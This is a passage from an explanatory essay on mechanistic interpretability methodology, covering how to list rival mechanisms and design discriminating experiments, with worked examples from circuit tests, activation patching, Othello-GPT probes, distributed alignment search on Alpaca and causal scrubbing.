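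- (d) The network uses the proposed algorithm, but in other components or in several places.
- (e) Several mechanisms produce the behaviour together.

It makes sense to start with (a), because if chance explains the result there may be no mechanism to argue about. Shortcuts come next because a researcher can often spot one just by reading the test inputs.

### A claim that can have rivals

A researcher can't list the rivals to a vague claim, because nobody can say what would be true if it were false. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) shows how to make a vague claim precise in steps. Its example is about feature-selective neurons, which respond strongly to one feature, such as curves, and weakly to others.

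In the first version, selective neurons are the foundation of how a network functions. "Foundation" could mean almost anything, so no experiment could count against this claim. In the second version, if selectivity is important, researchers should find selective neurons. That could turn out false, but some selective neurons would probably appear by chance, and they could exist without the network needing them. In the third version, selectivity is necessary for the best test accuracy, so ablating selective neurons should lower accuracy. This is a causal claim that a specific experiment can test, but it is still only one hypothesis.

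To get from the third version to the fourth, the researcher asks what else the network might be doing and adds that as a rival. If single neurons matter, ablating a curve neuron should lower accuracy on pictures of round objects, and the drop should be larger for more selective neurons. Alternatively, the network might represent curves by a pattern across many neurons, which is a direction in activation space. In that case, removing the direction should lower accuracy more than ablating single neurons.

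Even the fourth version needs care, because there are far more directions than neurons. Someone who searches for the most damaging direction will probably find one that does more damage than any neuron, whichever hypothesis is true. The researcher should instead choose the direction for how well it responds to curves, using separate data. Leavitt and Morcos also point out that ablation only shows the effect of removing a neuron from a network that trained with it. In other work, they discouraged neurons from becoming selective for particular image classes during training, and found that this selectivity was mostly unnecessary and that networks sometimes performed better without it.

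### Chance and artefacts

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity significantly predicted the emotional situation. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, and with that many tests, some will pass by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a position paper first posted in December 2025, collects similar results in which probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit searches gave plausible explanations of neural networks with random parameters. For example, probes on an untrained copy of BERT, a 2018 language model, predicted from its activations whether film reviews were positive.

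The follow-up experiment compared probes on the trained BERT with probes on 100 randomised copies. Probes on every layer of the trained model beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than probes on the randomised copies. The later layers did show an upward trend. Even a random network gives different words different activations, so a probe can learn which words go with praise. When the probes predicted parts of speech instead, only the middle layers were significantly better than the random copies.

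The other layers may still contain the information, but these results show that a probe's success is weak evidence that training put it there. The choice of random network also matters. In a third experiment, probes on a small language model called Pythia-160m predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. This time the randomised copies kept the trained model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token before the first layer. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location, and random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers did better than the random ones, clearly so by the end of the network, which suggests that they add to the information in the embeddings.

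If k out of B random networks score at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is (1 + k)/(B + 1). With 20 random networks, none of which scores as well as the trained one, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 5%.

A researcher can sometimes name a specific artefact as a rival explanation, rather than only comparing a result with noise. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's answer. Leavitt and Morcos recount that many of these maps barely changed when researchers randomised the network's parameters, and that they looked much like the output of an ordinary edge detector. "The map shows edges" is a much more useful rival than "the map is noise" because it explains why the maps looked convincing.

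The way a study scores its results can also create an effect. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical audit of a model that labels patients' descriptions of heart attacks as urgent. The original study counts a component as important if restoring it raises the probability of the word "urgent". When the auditors instead measure the logit of "urgent" minus the logit of "non urgent", several of those components have no effect or even push the model toward the wrong label.

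*Dead Salmons* proposes treating every explanation as a statistical estimate. A researcher would state which questions about the network the explanation has to answer, which forms of explanation are allowed, and how to measure errors. The best explanation e is then the one with the lowest average error,

L(e) = average over questions q of D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q),

where D measures how far apart the two answers are. Researchers would report their uncertainty about e, much as a pollster reports a margin of error. If several explanations tie for the lowest error, they would report all of them. This is helpful for finding rivals because it makes researchers write down the set from which they chose their explanation. The paper exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses.

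### Why beating random subnetworks isn't enough

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) applied formal tests to six published circuits. Two were synthetic circuits that their designers had built into a network, so the right answer was known. The other four came from trained transformers and were the indirect-object, induction, docstring and greater-than circuits. The induction circuit continues a repeated sequence (after "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", it predicts "ley"). The docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in the description of a Python function. The greater-than circuit completes a phrase like "from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

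Three of the tests were strict. The circuit should outperform the full model about as often as the full model outperforms the circuit, the rest of the network should retain no information about the task once the circuit is removed, and the circuit should contain no unnecessary connections.

| Circuit | Matches the full model | Nothing relevant left outside it | No unnecessary connections |
|---|---|---|---|
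| Two synthetic circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Shi and colleagues could remove about half the connections in the greater-than circuit, and about 20% of those in the indirect-object circuit, with little loss of faithfulness.

They also ran an easier test that compared each circuit with 100 random subnetworks, built by joining random paths from input to output. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random subnetworks with 90% as many connections as the full model. The other two circuits were more faithful than random subnetworks with 30% as many. So chance is a poor explanation of these circuits' faithfulness.

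But comparing a circuit with random subnetworks can't exclude a rival mechanism, because the random subnetworks are very unlikely to contain one. There are about 3 × 10^28 ways to choose 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. Even if a trillion of those sets were excellent circuits for the task, 100 random draws would almost certainly miss them all. The 13-head circuit that Wang and colleagues used as a baseline matched the full model more closely than their own circuit did, so it would very likely have outperformed the random subnetworks too.

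The test provides even less evidence about algorithms. It measures how well a set of connections reproduces the output, so two researchers who propose the same connections get the same score, even if one thinks the connections drop repeated names and the other thinks they count names.

Another of the study's results was probably an artefact. For the indirect-object and greater-than tasks, removing the circuit did more damage than removing the entire model when Shi and colleagues replaced activations with values from altered prompts, but not when they replaced them with zeros. They concluded that researchers can't judge a circuit's quality only by the damage from removing it.

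### When patching creates the effect

Activation patching can also produce a misleading result when the researcher patches a single direction instead of a whole component. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, by Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda, explains how. To patch from prompt A into prompt B along a direction v of length 1, the researcher calculates

patched activation = act_B + (p_A − p_B)v,

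where act_B is the activation on prompt B, and p_A and p_B are the amounts of v in the two activations.

Suppose an activation is (1, 0) on prompt A and (−1, 0) on prompt B. Nothing later in the network uses the first number. The second number could change the output, but it is zero on both prompts. Patching either number alone from one prompt into the other therefore has no effect on the output.

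Now suppose the researcher patches along the diagonal, v = (1, 1)/√2. Then p_A is 1/√2 and p_B is −1/√2, so the patched activation is (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1). The second number is now 1, a value it had on neither prompt. The output changes as if the patch had transferred the information, but through a route the network doesn't use on either prompt.

Makelov and colleagues found a real case in the indirect-object task. A direction in one MLP layer seemed to carry the position of the names, although that layer contributes almost nothing to the circuit. They had found it by searching for directions with a large effect on the output, which can easily select a diagonal like the one above. But they used the same method elsewhere to find a direction that does carry the position, and confirmed it with further experiments. They recommend patching in the residual stream, where this problem is less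 likely.

Makelov et al. acknowledge another possible interpretation, in which the layer contains two directions that both carry the information but normally cancel out. They consider this unlikely because nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components would have to contain such a pair. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) disputes their argument.

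Later work has tried to avoid this problem. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) chose directions for their independence from one another, not the size of their effect, and patched them in the residual stream. This precaution seems sensible whichever side of the dispute is right, because a direction selected for its effect will naturally have one.

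### Shortcuts

Training rewards correct predictions, so a model that can make them with a simple rule has little pressure to learn anything more. Lan and colleagues summarize this as "Models are lazy learners" and advise researchers to look for such rules. They also suggest looking for sub-tasks that improve accuracy on only some inputs, since a network can learn a sub-task even if it helps only slightly.

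In their addition example, a network might learn to add each pair of digits separately without carrying, which they call BaseAdd. This gives the right digit whenever there is no carry from the column to the right. For two random two-digit numbers, the units add up to ten or more in 45% of cases, so BaseAdd gets the tens digit right in the other 55%. A researcher who tested only sums without a carry could not distinguish BaseAdd from real addition.

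The indirect-object task has a possible shortcut as well. In the sentence about Mary, John and the drink, the repeated name is also the last name before the blank. A network could output whichever name did not come last, without detecting that "John" occurs twice. To find rules like this, a researcher can read a sample of the test inputs and look for other features that the correct answers share.

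### Another algorithm, or another vocabulary

Lan and colleagues also warn against a bias toward elegant algorithms. People like explanations that are short and easy to follow, but training does not select for either quality. The three steps of the indirect-object algorithm are what a person might write down before looking at the network, which is a reason to look harder for alternatives. Lan and colleagues offer all of this advice as examples for the field to refine, and report no experiments to support it.

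A researcher may also miss a different algorithm by describing the network's computation with the wrong variables. One example is Othello-GPT, a small transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. In Othello, players take turns placing black or white discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip any of the opponent's discs that they enclose in a line.

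*Emergent World Representations* (2022) tested whether the network nevertheless keeps track of the board by training probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes, which only compute weighted sums of the activations, did poorly, but nonlinear probes, which are small neural networks, did very well. These results suggested that Othello-GPT stores the board in a nonlinear code.

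In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) changed the labels from black and white to "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player whose turn it is. Linear probes then worked almost perfectly.

| Method | Best accuracy in any layer |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on an untrained network | 37% |
| Guessing the most common state of each square at each turn | 61.8% |
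| Linear probe for black, white or empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear probe for black, white or empty | 98.7% |
| Linear probe for mine, yours or empty | 99.6% |

Whether a linear probe works can depend on how the discs are labelled. Let m be +1 if a disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. The disc is black when m × t = +1. No weighted sum of m and t always has the same sign as their product, so a linear probe for black fails even if the network stores both m and t linearly. A nonlinear probe can learn to multiply them, and researchers mistook this nonlinearity in the probe for a property of the network.

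Intervening on the network did not expose the mistake, because edits based on either description worked about equally well. The first study had changed the network's moves by using its nonlinear probe to edit the activations, and Nanda and colleagues did it by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction. The number of wrong and missing moves for the edited board averaged 2.72 without an edit, 0.12 with the nonlinear edit and 0.10 with the linear one. Other evidence favours the linear description. For example, some attention heads attend only to every other move, as a network tracking "mine" and "yours" might need to do. Nanda and colleagues say that their results add to the earlier study without contradicting it, and a nonlinear probe can still read black and white.

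Suppose a researcher considers only whether the code for black and white is linear or nonlinear. After excluding a linear code, they would feel safe in accepting a nonlinear one, and would miss the simpler code because the labels were wrong. One way to look for better labels is to ask what the task requires. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), which found almost the same accuracies, points out that the rules for a legal move depend only on which discs are yours and which are your opponent's, so they are the same for both players.

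### Another place, or a second copy

Rivals of kind (d) are easier to list, because a researcher can inspect every component. For each part of a proposed circuit, the researcher can ask which other components receive the same information and could pass it on.

*Dead Salmons* gives a minimal example. An input X is 0 or 1. Two components, A and B, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. A circuit with only A or only B is perfectly faithful, as is the correct circuit, which contains both. Choosing the smallest circuit rules out the correct one. A researcher can distinguish the three circuits only by intervening on A and B separately. For example, setting A to 1 when X is 0 makes the network output 1, but the circuit with only B still predicts 0.

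Larger networks also have this kind of redundancy. In 2017, researchers found a single neuron that tracked sentiment in a network trained to predict text. Leavitt and Morcos cite later work in which ablating that neuron had very little effect on the network's ability to detect sentiment. The neuron may well represent sentiment, but the rest of the network must be able to detect sentiment without it.

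Successfully editing a fact is also poor evidence of where the network stores it. Some methods change a model's output about a fact, such as a landmark's location, by slightly changing the parameters of one layer. According to Makelov and colleagues, earlier work had shown that such edits succeed whether or not the fact is in that layer. They explain this by the same mechanism as the diagonal patch, in which an intervention opens a route that the network does not normally use.

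### Several mechanisms at once

Othello-GPT also provides a case of kind (e). If the network works out the board first and then uses it to find legal moves, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of the game, the network often has all the legal moves correct in an earlier layer than the one where probes can recover the whole board. They suggest that the network uses a shortcut at this stage. As the board fills up, it becomes more likely that every empty square is a legal move, so the network may need to know little more than which squares are empty.

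But when they edited the board in 1,000 late-game positions, the predicted moves still changed to match, with an average of only 0.11 errors, so the board must still have an influence. They conclude that the network probably contains several circuits for the same task. They also considered whether the result was an artefact, because the network might not need all 64 squares to be right before it can find the moves, but less demanding versions of the test showed a similar pattern.

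When two mechanisms operate together, two studies can easily each find only one of them. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism in a small network, until a third concluded that both were partly right. Combinations therefore belong on the list, as with the Great Lakes, especially where different inputs might call for different mechanisms. This makes the list much longer, since five candidates give 31 possibilities when counted alone and in every combination.

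### A list for one claim

Going through the five kinds for the indirect-object circuit gives a list like this:

| Kind | Rival to "these 26 heads find the repeated name and drop it" | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | The high faithfulness score comes from the choice of ablation | The score changes a lot with the ablation |
| (b) | The network outputs whichever name did not come last | Repeating "Mary" in an extra sentence increases errors, which this rule does not predict |
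| (c) | The network counts the names and favours the rarer one | The extra sentences do not separate this from dropping repeated names |
| (d) | Other heads carry out the same three steps | A circuit with half the heads scores at least as well |
| (e) | The network drops repeated names and also avoids the last one | This could explain the size of the increase in errors |

The last row comes from a test in which Wang and colleagues repeated both names, with "John" still last. The model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time. If it only dropped repeated names, or only counted them, the two names would tie and it should be wrong about half the time. If it only avoided the last name, the extra sentence should make no difference, and the error rate should stay near the normal 0.7%. The result lies between these two predictions. The model may combine mechanisms, though something else that breaks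 the tie would also fit. To notice that neither prediction matches the result, a researcher has to work out each one as a number, not just as a rise or fall.

### What no list can guarantee

A researcher who goes through the kinds of mechanism is less likely to overlook an obvious rival, but still can't be sure the list is complete. Stanford's problem of unconceived alternatives still applies, and Othello-GPT shows that it can arise even when the options seem to cover every case. Researchers can check every candidate of a given type in tiny networks but not in language models. AI agents can now propose more hypotheses than a person would, but those hypotheses may still use the wrong variables.

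*Dead Salmons* says that when researchers choose from a short list, readers should treat the restriction "as an assumption rather than a finding".

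## How is an experiment designed so that the rivals predict different results?

After listing the rival mechanisms, a researcher works out what each one predicts. A simple way to do this is to draw a table with a row for each rival and a column for each possible experiment, and to fill in the predicted results before running anything. An experiment can distinguish between rivals only if their entries in its column differ.

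### A worked example

Suppose a language model judges whether an amount lies within a range. Asked about 5.00 and a range from 4.00 to 6.50, it answers Yes. A researcher has found a site inside the network (some of the activations at one layer and one position in the text) that seems to matter for this task. It might store:

- whether the amount is at or above the lower bound, while another part of the network checks the upper bound
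- the distance between the amount and the midpoint of the range, which the network then compares with half the width of the range
- the finished answer, Yes or No

With activation patching, the researcher copies the site's value from a run on another question (the source) into a run on the original question (the base). The rest of the network still processes the base question. Source 1 is whether 2.50 lies between 2.00 and 9.50, and source 2 is whether 8.00 lies between 2.00 and 6.00.

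If the site stores the lower-bound check, neither source should change the model's answer, because 2.50 and 8.00 are both above 2.00, just as 5.00 is above 4.00. The model should answer Yes both times, even though the correct answer to source 2 is No.

If the site stores the distance from the midpoint, both answers should be No. The base range has its midpoint at 5.25 and extends 1.25 on either side, so the network should accept any distance up to 1.25. The distances in the two sources are 3.25 and 4.00, which are both too large for the base range, although 3.25 was small enough for the wide range in source 1.

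If the site stores the finished answer, the model should repeat each source's answer, Yes for source 1 and No for source 2.

Real interventions don't always work as intended, because the auxiliary assumptions behind them can fail. Suppose each experiment has a 90% chance of giving the output that the true hypothesis predicts, the two experiments are independent, and the researcher starts with equal confidence in all three hypotheses. The model outputs Yes in both experiments.

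| The site stores | Source 1 | Source 2 | Accuracy after ablation | Probability of Yes, Yes | Probability of the hypothesis afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-bound check | Yes | Yes | Falls | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Distance from midpoint | No | No | Falls | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Finished answer | Yes | No | Falls | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.10 |

The last column is each hypothesis's probability of producing Yes, Yes, divided by the total for all three, 0.91.

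The same calculation can compare two hypotheses at a time. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other, and multiplying the earlier odds by this ratio gives the new odds. A Yes with source 1 has probability 0.9 if the site stores the lower-bound check and 0.1 if it stores the distance, so the ratio is 9. A Yes is equally likely if the site stores the lower-bound check or the finished answer, so the ratio for those two hypotheses is 1 and their odds don't change. Separating them requires source 2. A yes-or-no result divides the hypotheses into only two groups, so separating three hypotheses takes at least two such experiments.

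The ranking of the hypotheses depends on the assumption that the two experiments are independent. If something about the site made them succeed or fail together, the same result would give the lower-bound check a probability of 0.90, the distance hypothesis 0.10 and the finished answer 0. The lower-bound check would still lead, but the distance hypothesis would now be second. Sources that differ in many ways are less likely to all share one hidden fault.

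Ablating the site would be much less useful here, because the site has a role in the answer under all three hypotheses, so accuracy should fall under each of them. If a fall, even a large one, is equally probable under all three, every likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability of each hypothesis stays at one third.

The researcher could improve the ablation by predicting *which* answers go wrong. If it removes the lower-bound check, the network might still reject amounts above the upper bound, but if it removes the finished answer, the network probably couldn't. The intervention would be the same, but the rivals would now have different entries in its column.

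The table also omits the rival hypothesis that the site does nothing. If that were true, overwriting the site would leave the base answer unchanged, and the model would again output Yes, Yes. The ablation does help test this rival, because ablating an inert site should have no effect. Using inputs for which the favoured hypothesis predicts a changed answer would avoid the problem altogether.

### Four causal models of Alpaca

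The example simplifies an experiment by Wu and colleagues (2023). *Interpretability at Scale* studied Alpaca, a seven-billion-parameter language model that Stanford researchers had trained to follow instructions. Alpaca had to say yes if a price fell between two others and no if it didn't. It was right about 85% of the time.

Wu and colleagues wrote each hypothesis as a causal model, a short program with named intermediate variables. An interchange intervention makes the same change to the program and the network. The researcher runs the program on a base input, but sets one variable to the value it has on a source input. The program's output is the prediction for the network. The researcher then tests the prediction by activation patching, copying the activations that supposedly store that variable from the network's source run into its base run. If the hypothesis is right, the network's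 output should match the program's.

In one of their examples, the base input is 1.50 with a range from 2.50 to 7.50, and the source input is 9.50 with a range from 3.50 to 8.50. The correct answer to both is No. The lower-bound hypothesis predicts that the patched model will answer Yes, because 9.50 passes the source's lower-bound check and 1.50 is below the base's upper bound. The three rival hypotheses predict No, so a Yes would count against all of them. If the site stored the finished answer, patching would carry over the source's No, and if the site were inert, the base's No would remain. The distance hypothesis also predicts No, because 9.50 is 3.50 from the midpoint of the source range, while the base range extends only 2.50 from its midpoint.

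The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of pairs for which the network's patched output matches the program's. Wu and colleagues searched many positions and layers for each causal model and reported the highest IIA they found.

| Causal model | What the site should store | Highest IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Whether the price is at or above the lower bound | 0.90 |
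| Left and right boundary | That check, and the matching check for the upper bound | 0.86 |
| Mid-point distance | The midpoint of the range | 0.70 |
| Bracket identity | The range itself, as one value | 0.72 |

The second boundary model includes the first, so the two are not really rivals. Wu and colleagues suggest that the second model's slightly lower score reflects the difficulty of aligning two variables at once. They concluded that Alpaca solves the problem with two yes-or-no checks. The network completed the checks at one position by about the tenth layer and later copied the results to the last position, where it produces the answer.

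The scores of 0.70 and 0.72 look respectable for hypotheses that the study treated as wrong, partly because many pairs of base and source questions don't discriminate between the hypotheses. Suppose the price in every question is equally likely to fall below, inside or above the range, which gives nine equally likely combinations of base and source. A site that stored the finished answer would match the predictions of the lower-bound hypothesis in six of them, and so would an inert site. Either site would therefore give the false hypothesis an IIA of about 0.67. Either would score zero on the three combinations where the hypotheses predict different results, so reporting those pairs separately would be much more informative.

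Alpaca's score of 0.90 is well above 0.67. If the study's pairs were mixed in roughly this way, its result also counts against the finished answer, although Wu and colleagues did not test that as a causal model. They acknowledge that they tested only some of the programs that could solve the task. Adding another would have mainly required computing time, about an hour and a half per alignment on one processor.

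### Searching for the site

In early work with interchange interventions, researchers chose the site themselves. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out that researchers who test the wrong sites may miss a causal structure that exists. A variable may also be spread over many neurons, none of which stores it alone.

Wu and colleagues therefore used an automatic search to find it. Distributed alignment search (DAS) rotates the activations, which means describing the same list of numbers along new axes. It copies some of the rotated coordinates from the source run, rotates the result back and lets the network continue. It then adjusts the rotation, but not the network's parameters, until the outputs match the causal model's predictions as often as possible. The version used on Alpaca, Boundless DAS, also learns how many coordinates to copy. Successful alignments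 needed only 5–10% of them, but the share can be far larger in other cases. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, an alignment for the correct name in the indirect-object task took up 47% of the activations at its site.

The search reduces the risk of missing a variable but raises the risk of finding one that isn't there. Lin and Liu warn that a high IIA can come from a spurious alignment that the search learned. Later proofs show that a flexible enough mapping can fit any algorithm. Alpaca's highest score, 0.90, was above its ordinary accuracy of 0.85. The test pairs for that causal model may have been easier, but the search may also have learned to do some of the task.

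The same doubt affects one of the study's more surprising results. Wu and colleagues applied the two-boundary alignment to 1,000 inputs that Alpaca got wrong, and its best IIA was still 0.71. They suggest that the model was using the same mechanism on these inputs and narrowly missing the right answer. But if the learned intervention had itself become good at producing correct answers, it would also score well on these inputs. Both explanations predict this result, so it can't show which is right.

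In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) measure how much the search in distributed alignment search (DAS) adds to an intervention's effect. They compare it with copying the entire state at a site from the source run, which involves no learning. At the readout, the last state before the output, copying the entire state moves the answer exactly as far as replacing the whole input. But in a small model that judges film reviews, one direction learned by DAS moved the answer three times as far.

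A part can have a larger effect than the whole if the other parts have the opposite effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that when a state is split into parts at right angles to each other, the effects of the parts add up, at least approximately, to the effect of the whole. If the whole has an effect of 1 and the learned direction has an effect of 3, the rest must contribute about −2. The search found that direction because its training objective rewarded any increase in the probability of the desired answer. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the input, most of the excess disappeared in all fourteen models they tested.

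At most sites deeper inside the networks, the learned directions had a larger effect than copying the whole state. At some of these sites, copying the whole state had no significant effect, so a researcher who looked only at the DAS result would have reported a variable where the network shows no sign of one. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* similarly compared its misleading direction with a patch of the full MLP layer.

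IIA is partly protected from this problem because it counts only whether the right answer scores highest, not by how much. Comparing causal models also helps, since the same search is run for each one. But some sets of outputs may be easier for a search to produce than others. When Wu and colleagues replaced the learned rotation with a random one, the two-boundary model fell from 0.83 to 0.53 at its main site, while the midpoint and bracket models still scored about 0.60 there. So the losing models had a slightly higher baseline, and most of their score needed no learning. The gap between the boundary models and the others is therefore more convincing than it looks from the raw scores alone.

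### Making a hypothesis precise enough to fail

An interchange intervention usually tests one or two variables and does not determine what the rest of the network is doing. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) is designed to test a whole explanation at once. Barez and colleagues list both methods as popular ways to check causal claims, and Geiger and colleagues (2025) describe both as cases of the theory of causal abstraction.

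To use causal scrubbing, a researcher has to state:

1. the steps of the proposed calculation, as a diagram
2. which part of the network carries out each step
3. by omission, which parts and connections don't matter

The diagram then implies that many changes to the model's activations should not harm its performance. If two inputs give the same value at some step, the researcher should be able to swap the activations of the corresponding part of the model. Parts that the diagram leaves out can take their activations from any input. The algorithm works backwards from the output and makes as many of these swaps as the diagram allows, all in one run. If the explanation is right, the model should still perform as well as before.

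In the number-range example, the lower-bound hypothesis allows exchanges with both sources, because the amount passes the check in each. The finished-answer hypothesis allows only source 1. The distance hypothesis allows neither, since it requires a source with a distance of exactly 0.25, such as 3.25 in a range from 2.00 to 4.00. Redwood Research acknowledges that this strictness is a limitation for continuous quantities. If nothing in the data has exactly the same value, the method can't make a useful exchange, even though a source with a distance of 0.26 would have been a sensible test.

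The score is the share of performance that survives:

performance recovered = (loss with shuffled labels − loss after the exchanges) / (loss with shuffled labels − normal loss),

where loss measures how wrong the outputs are. A correct explanation should recover 100%.

Redwood Research tested explanations of induction in a two-layer language model. The first was simple and believed by many people: the responsible heads look for an earlier copy of the current token and predict whatever followed it. This explanation recovered only 35% of the performance. A revised explanation, in which the heads could compare three consecutive tokens instead of one and information could travel by some additional routes, recovered 86%.

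The 35% result is more informative than the 86%. It showed that an explanation that had seemed satisfactory was missing something, so the researchers had a reason to look for it. Some of the later improvement was inevitable, because a diagram with more routes allows fewer exchanges and so leaves the network closer to its normal state. Redwood Research also did not test another complete explanation the same way, so the 86% can't show that the revised explanation was the best available.

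Their other example, a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance, shows that adding detail to an explanation can lower its score. Two partly detailed explanations recovered 88% and 84%, but an explanation that combined their details recovered only 72%. A researcher who compared rivals by this score alone would tend to favour the vaguest, so rivals need to be about equally specific for the comparison to be fair. It's also unclear what score should count as a pass, since Redwood Research accepts explanations that fall short of 100% while allowing only exchanges that should be perfectly harmless. They admit that this is inconsistent.

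### False explanations that pass

Even an explanation with a perfect score can be wrong. In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer and colleagues (2023) built small calculations with known steps and tested false explanations of them. In one example, the task is to tell whether two binary digits differ. The calculation just outputs the first digit, so it is wrong half the time. The false explanation is that it outputs the second digit.

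Causal scrubbing tests the false explanation by keeping the second digit and replacing the first at random:

| Input | Correct answer | Actual output | Normal error | Average error after the exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The exchanges helped on two inputs and hurt on the other two, so the average error is 0.5 in both columns and the false explanation recovers 100% of the performance. Scheurer and colleagues recommend looking at individual inputs, where the difference is obvious, and being careful with networks that perform badly, since errors can cancel more easily in them.

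An explanation can also be true but too general to distinguish between rivals. If the explanation is only that one part of a network sorts a list, causal scrubbing can't tell which sorting algorithm that part uses, because every algorithm gives the same sorted list. If the explanation includes the intermediate steps of one algorithm, the test can reject it when the network uses another. Similarly, in the indirect-object circuit, "these heads find the remaining name" covers both dropping repeated names and counting names, so a researcher who wants to separate them has to include the count, or the list of repeated names, as its own step.

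Causal scrubbing also can't separate two features that always occur together in the data. If the repeated name is always the last name before the blank, exchanging inputs that agree on one feature will also preserve the other. To separate them, the researcher has to write new sentences in which the repeated name isn't the last one. Causal scrubbing also can't detect when a diagram assigns a function to a part that does nothing, because it only tests whether the model's behavior stays the same, and exchanging that part's activations never changes the behavior. Interchange interventions that predict a changed answer are better at catching this mistake.

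Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop causal scrubbing, commented on Scheurer and colleagues' post that he regretted calling the method a test of hypotheses. He would rather have said that it computes a strong prediction of a hypothesis, which one can then compare with what happens. In terms of the prediction table, causal scrubbing fills in one cell for one explanation, and the researcher still has to supply the other rows.

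He also suggested choosing the permitted exchanges that make the explanation look worst. Redwood Research had earlier proposed that an adversary could add details to an explanation to expose what it left out. Either would be a harder test than averaging over random exchanges, though Scheurer and colleagues expect that looking only at the worst case would have its own failures.

Few explanations of language models have come close to passing causal scrubbing. In a later review of Redwood Research's work, Shlegeris said he thought nobody had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a model beyond toy size. He also said the team had abandoned interpretability a few months after publishing. Another commenter replied that causal scrubbing had supported explanations of several tiny networks, including one that does modular arithmetic. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*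 (2025), which studies transformers with unusually few connections, reports that its circuits are not fully faithful by causal scrubbing's standard. It instead used ablation with average values, a test its circuits could satisfy much more easily.

### Would the method have noticed?

A prediction table lists what each hypothesis implies, but its probabilities depend on the method. The 90% in the worked example was invented. In a real study, a researcher needs to estimate roughly how often the method would give the same encouraging result if the mechanism weren't there.

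Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, draw on the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of a severe test, which a hypothesis passes only if it would probably have failed had it been false. They advise researchers to ask how likely their method is to reveal that a mechanism is absent, to make predictions that differ at least from those for an untrained network, and to check whether another plausible mechanism would give the same result.

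Passing a test is stronger evidence for an explanation when false explanations rarely pass it. Suppose a true explanation passes 95% of the time. If false explanations pass 80% of the time, a pass raises the probability of an explanation from 50% to only 54%. If they pass 5% of the time, a pass raises it to 95%. Studies often report how well the favoured explanation did, but that number is the same in both cases.

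Wu and colleagues measured something close to the missing baseline by running Boundless DAS on a network with Alpaca's architecture but random parameters. The network could barely do the task, yet the search found alignments with an IIA as high as 69%, about the same as always giving the most common answer (66%). It could even find directions that made the network output "dog" and "give" instead of "yes" and "no". So the method can reach a score of about 0.70, like the midpoint model's, even when the network's parameters are random.

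But the random network's alignments scored 0% on every further check, while Alpaca's held up:

| Change after the search | Alpaca's accuracy | Highest IIA |
|---|---|---|
| A different price range | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Irrelevant sentences before the question | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Answers "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no" | 0.84 | 0.83 |

These checks are much more severe than the original score, because the same search failed them when there was nothing to find. But they mainly exclude chance. An alignment with a different real variable might also have held in a new price range, and the last check excludes a site that stores the word "yes" but not one that stores a more abstract verdict. How severe a test is depends on the rival, so it makes sense to ask Vilas and colleagues' question for each row of the table.

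Testing a method on a random network can show how often it finds a mechanism that is absent. Vilas and colleagues recommend also testing the method on systems whose design is already known, to see whether it recognises the right mechanism and rejects the wrong ones.

Scheurer and colleagues did this with a calculation that adds four digits in a fixed order, testing one explanation for each of the 24 possible orders. The correct explanation had a loss of 0, against 68.2 for shuffled answers. Swapping the first two digits didn't change the loss, because their sum is the same. Every other reordering raised it, and explanations that got more of the steps wrong generally had higher losses. On this problem, causal scrubbing could therefore rank rivals as well as reject them. The same kind of exercise exposed the false explanation of the two binary digits, which a study of an ordinary network would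 probably have accepted.

Known mechanisms are helpful only if the researcher also tests wrong explanations of them. The two synthetic circuits in Shi and colleagues' study passed all three strict tests. This is evidence that correct circuits can pass, but it doesn't show how many incorrect ones would also pass. Méloux and colleagues checked every candidate explanation in some tiny networks and found that several incompatible ones could pass the interchange test.

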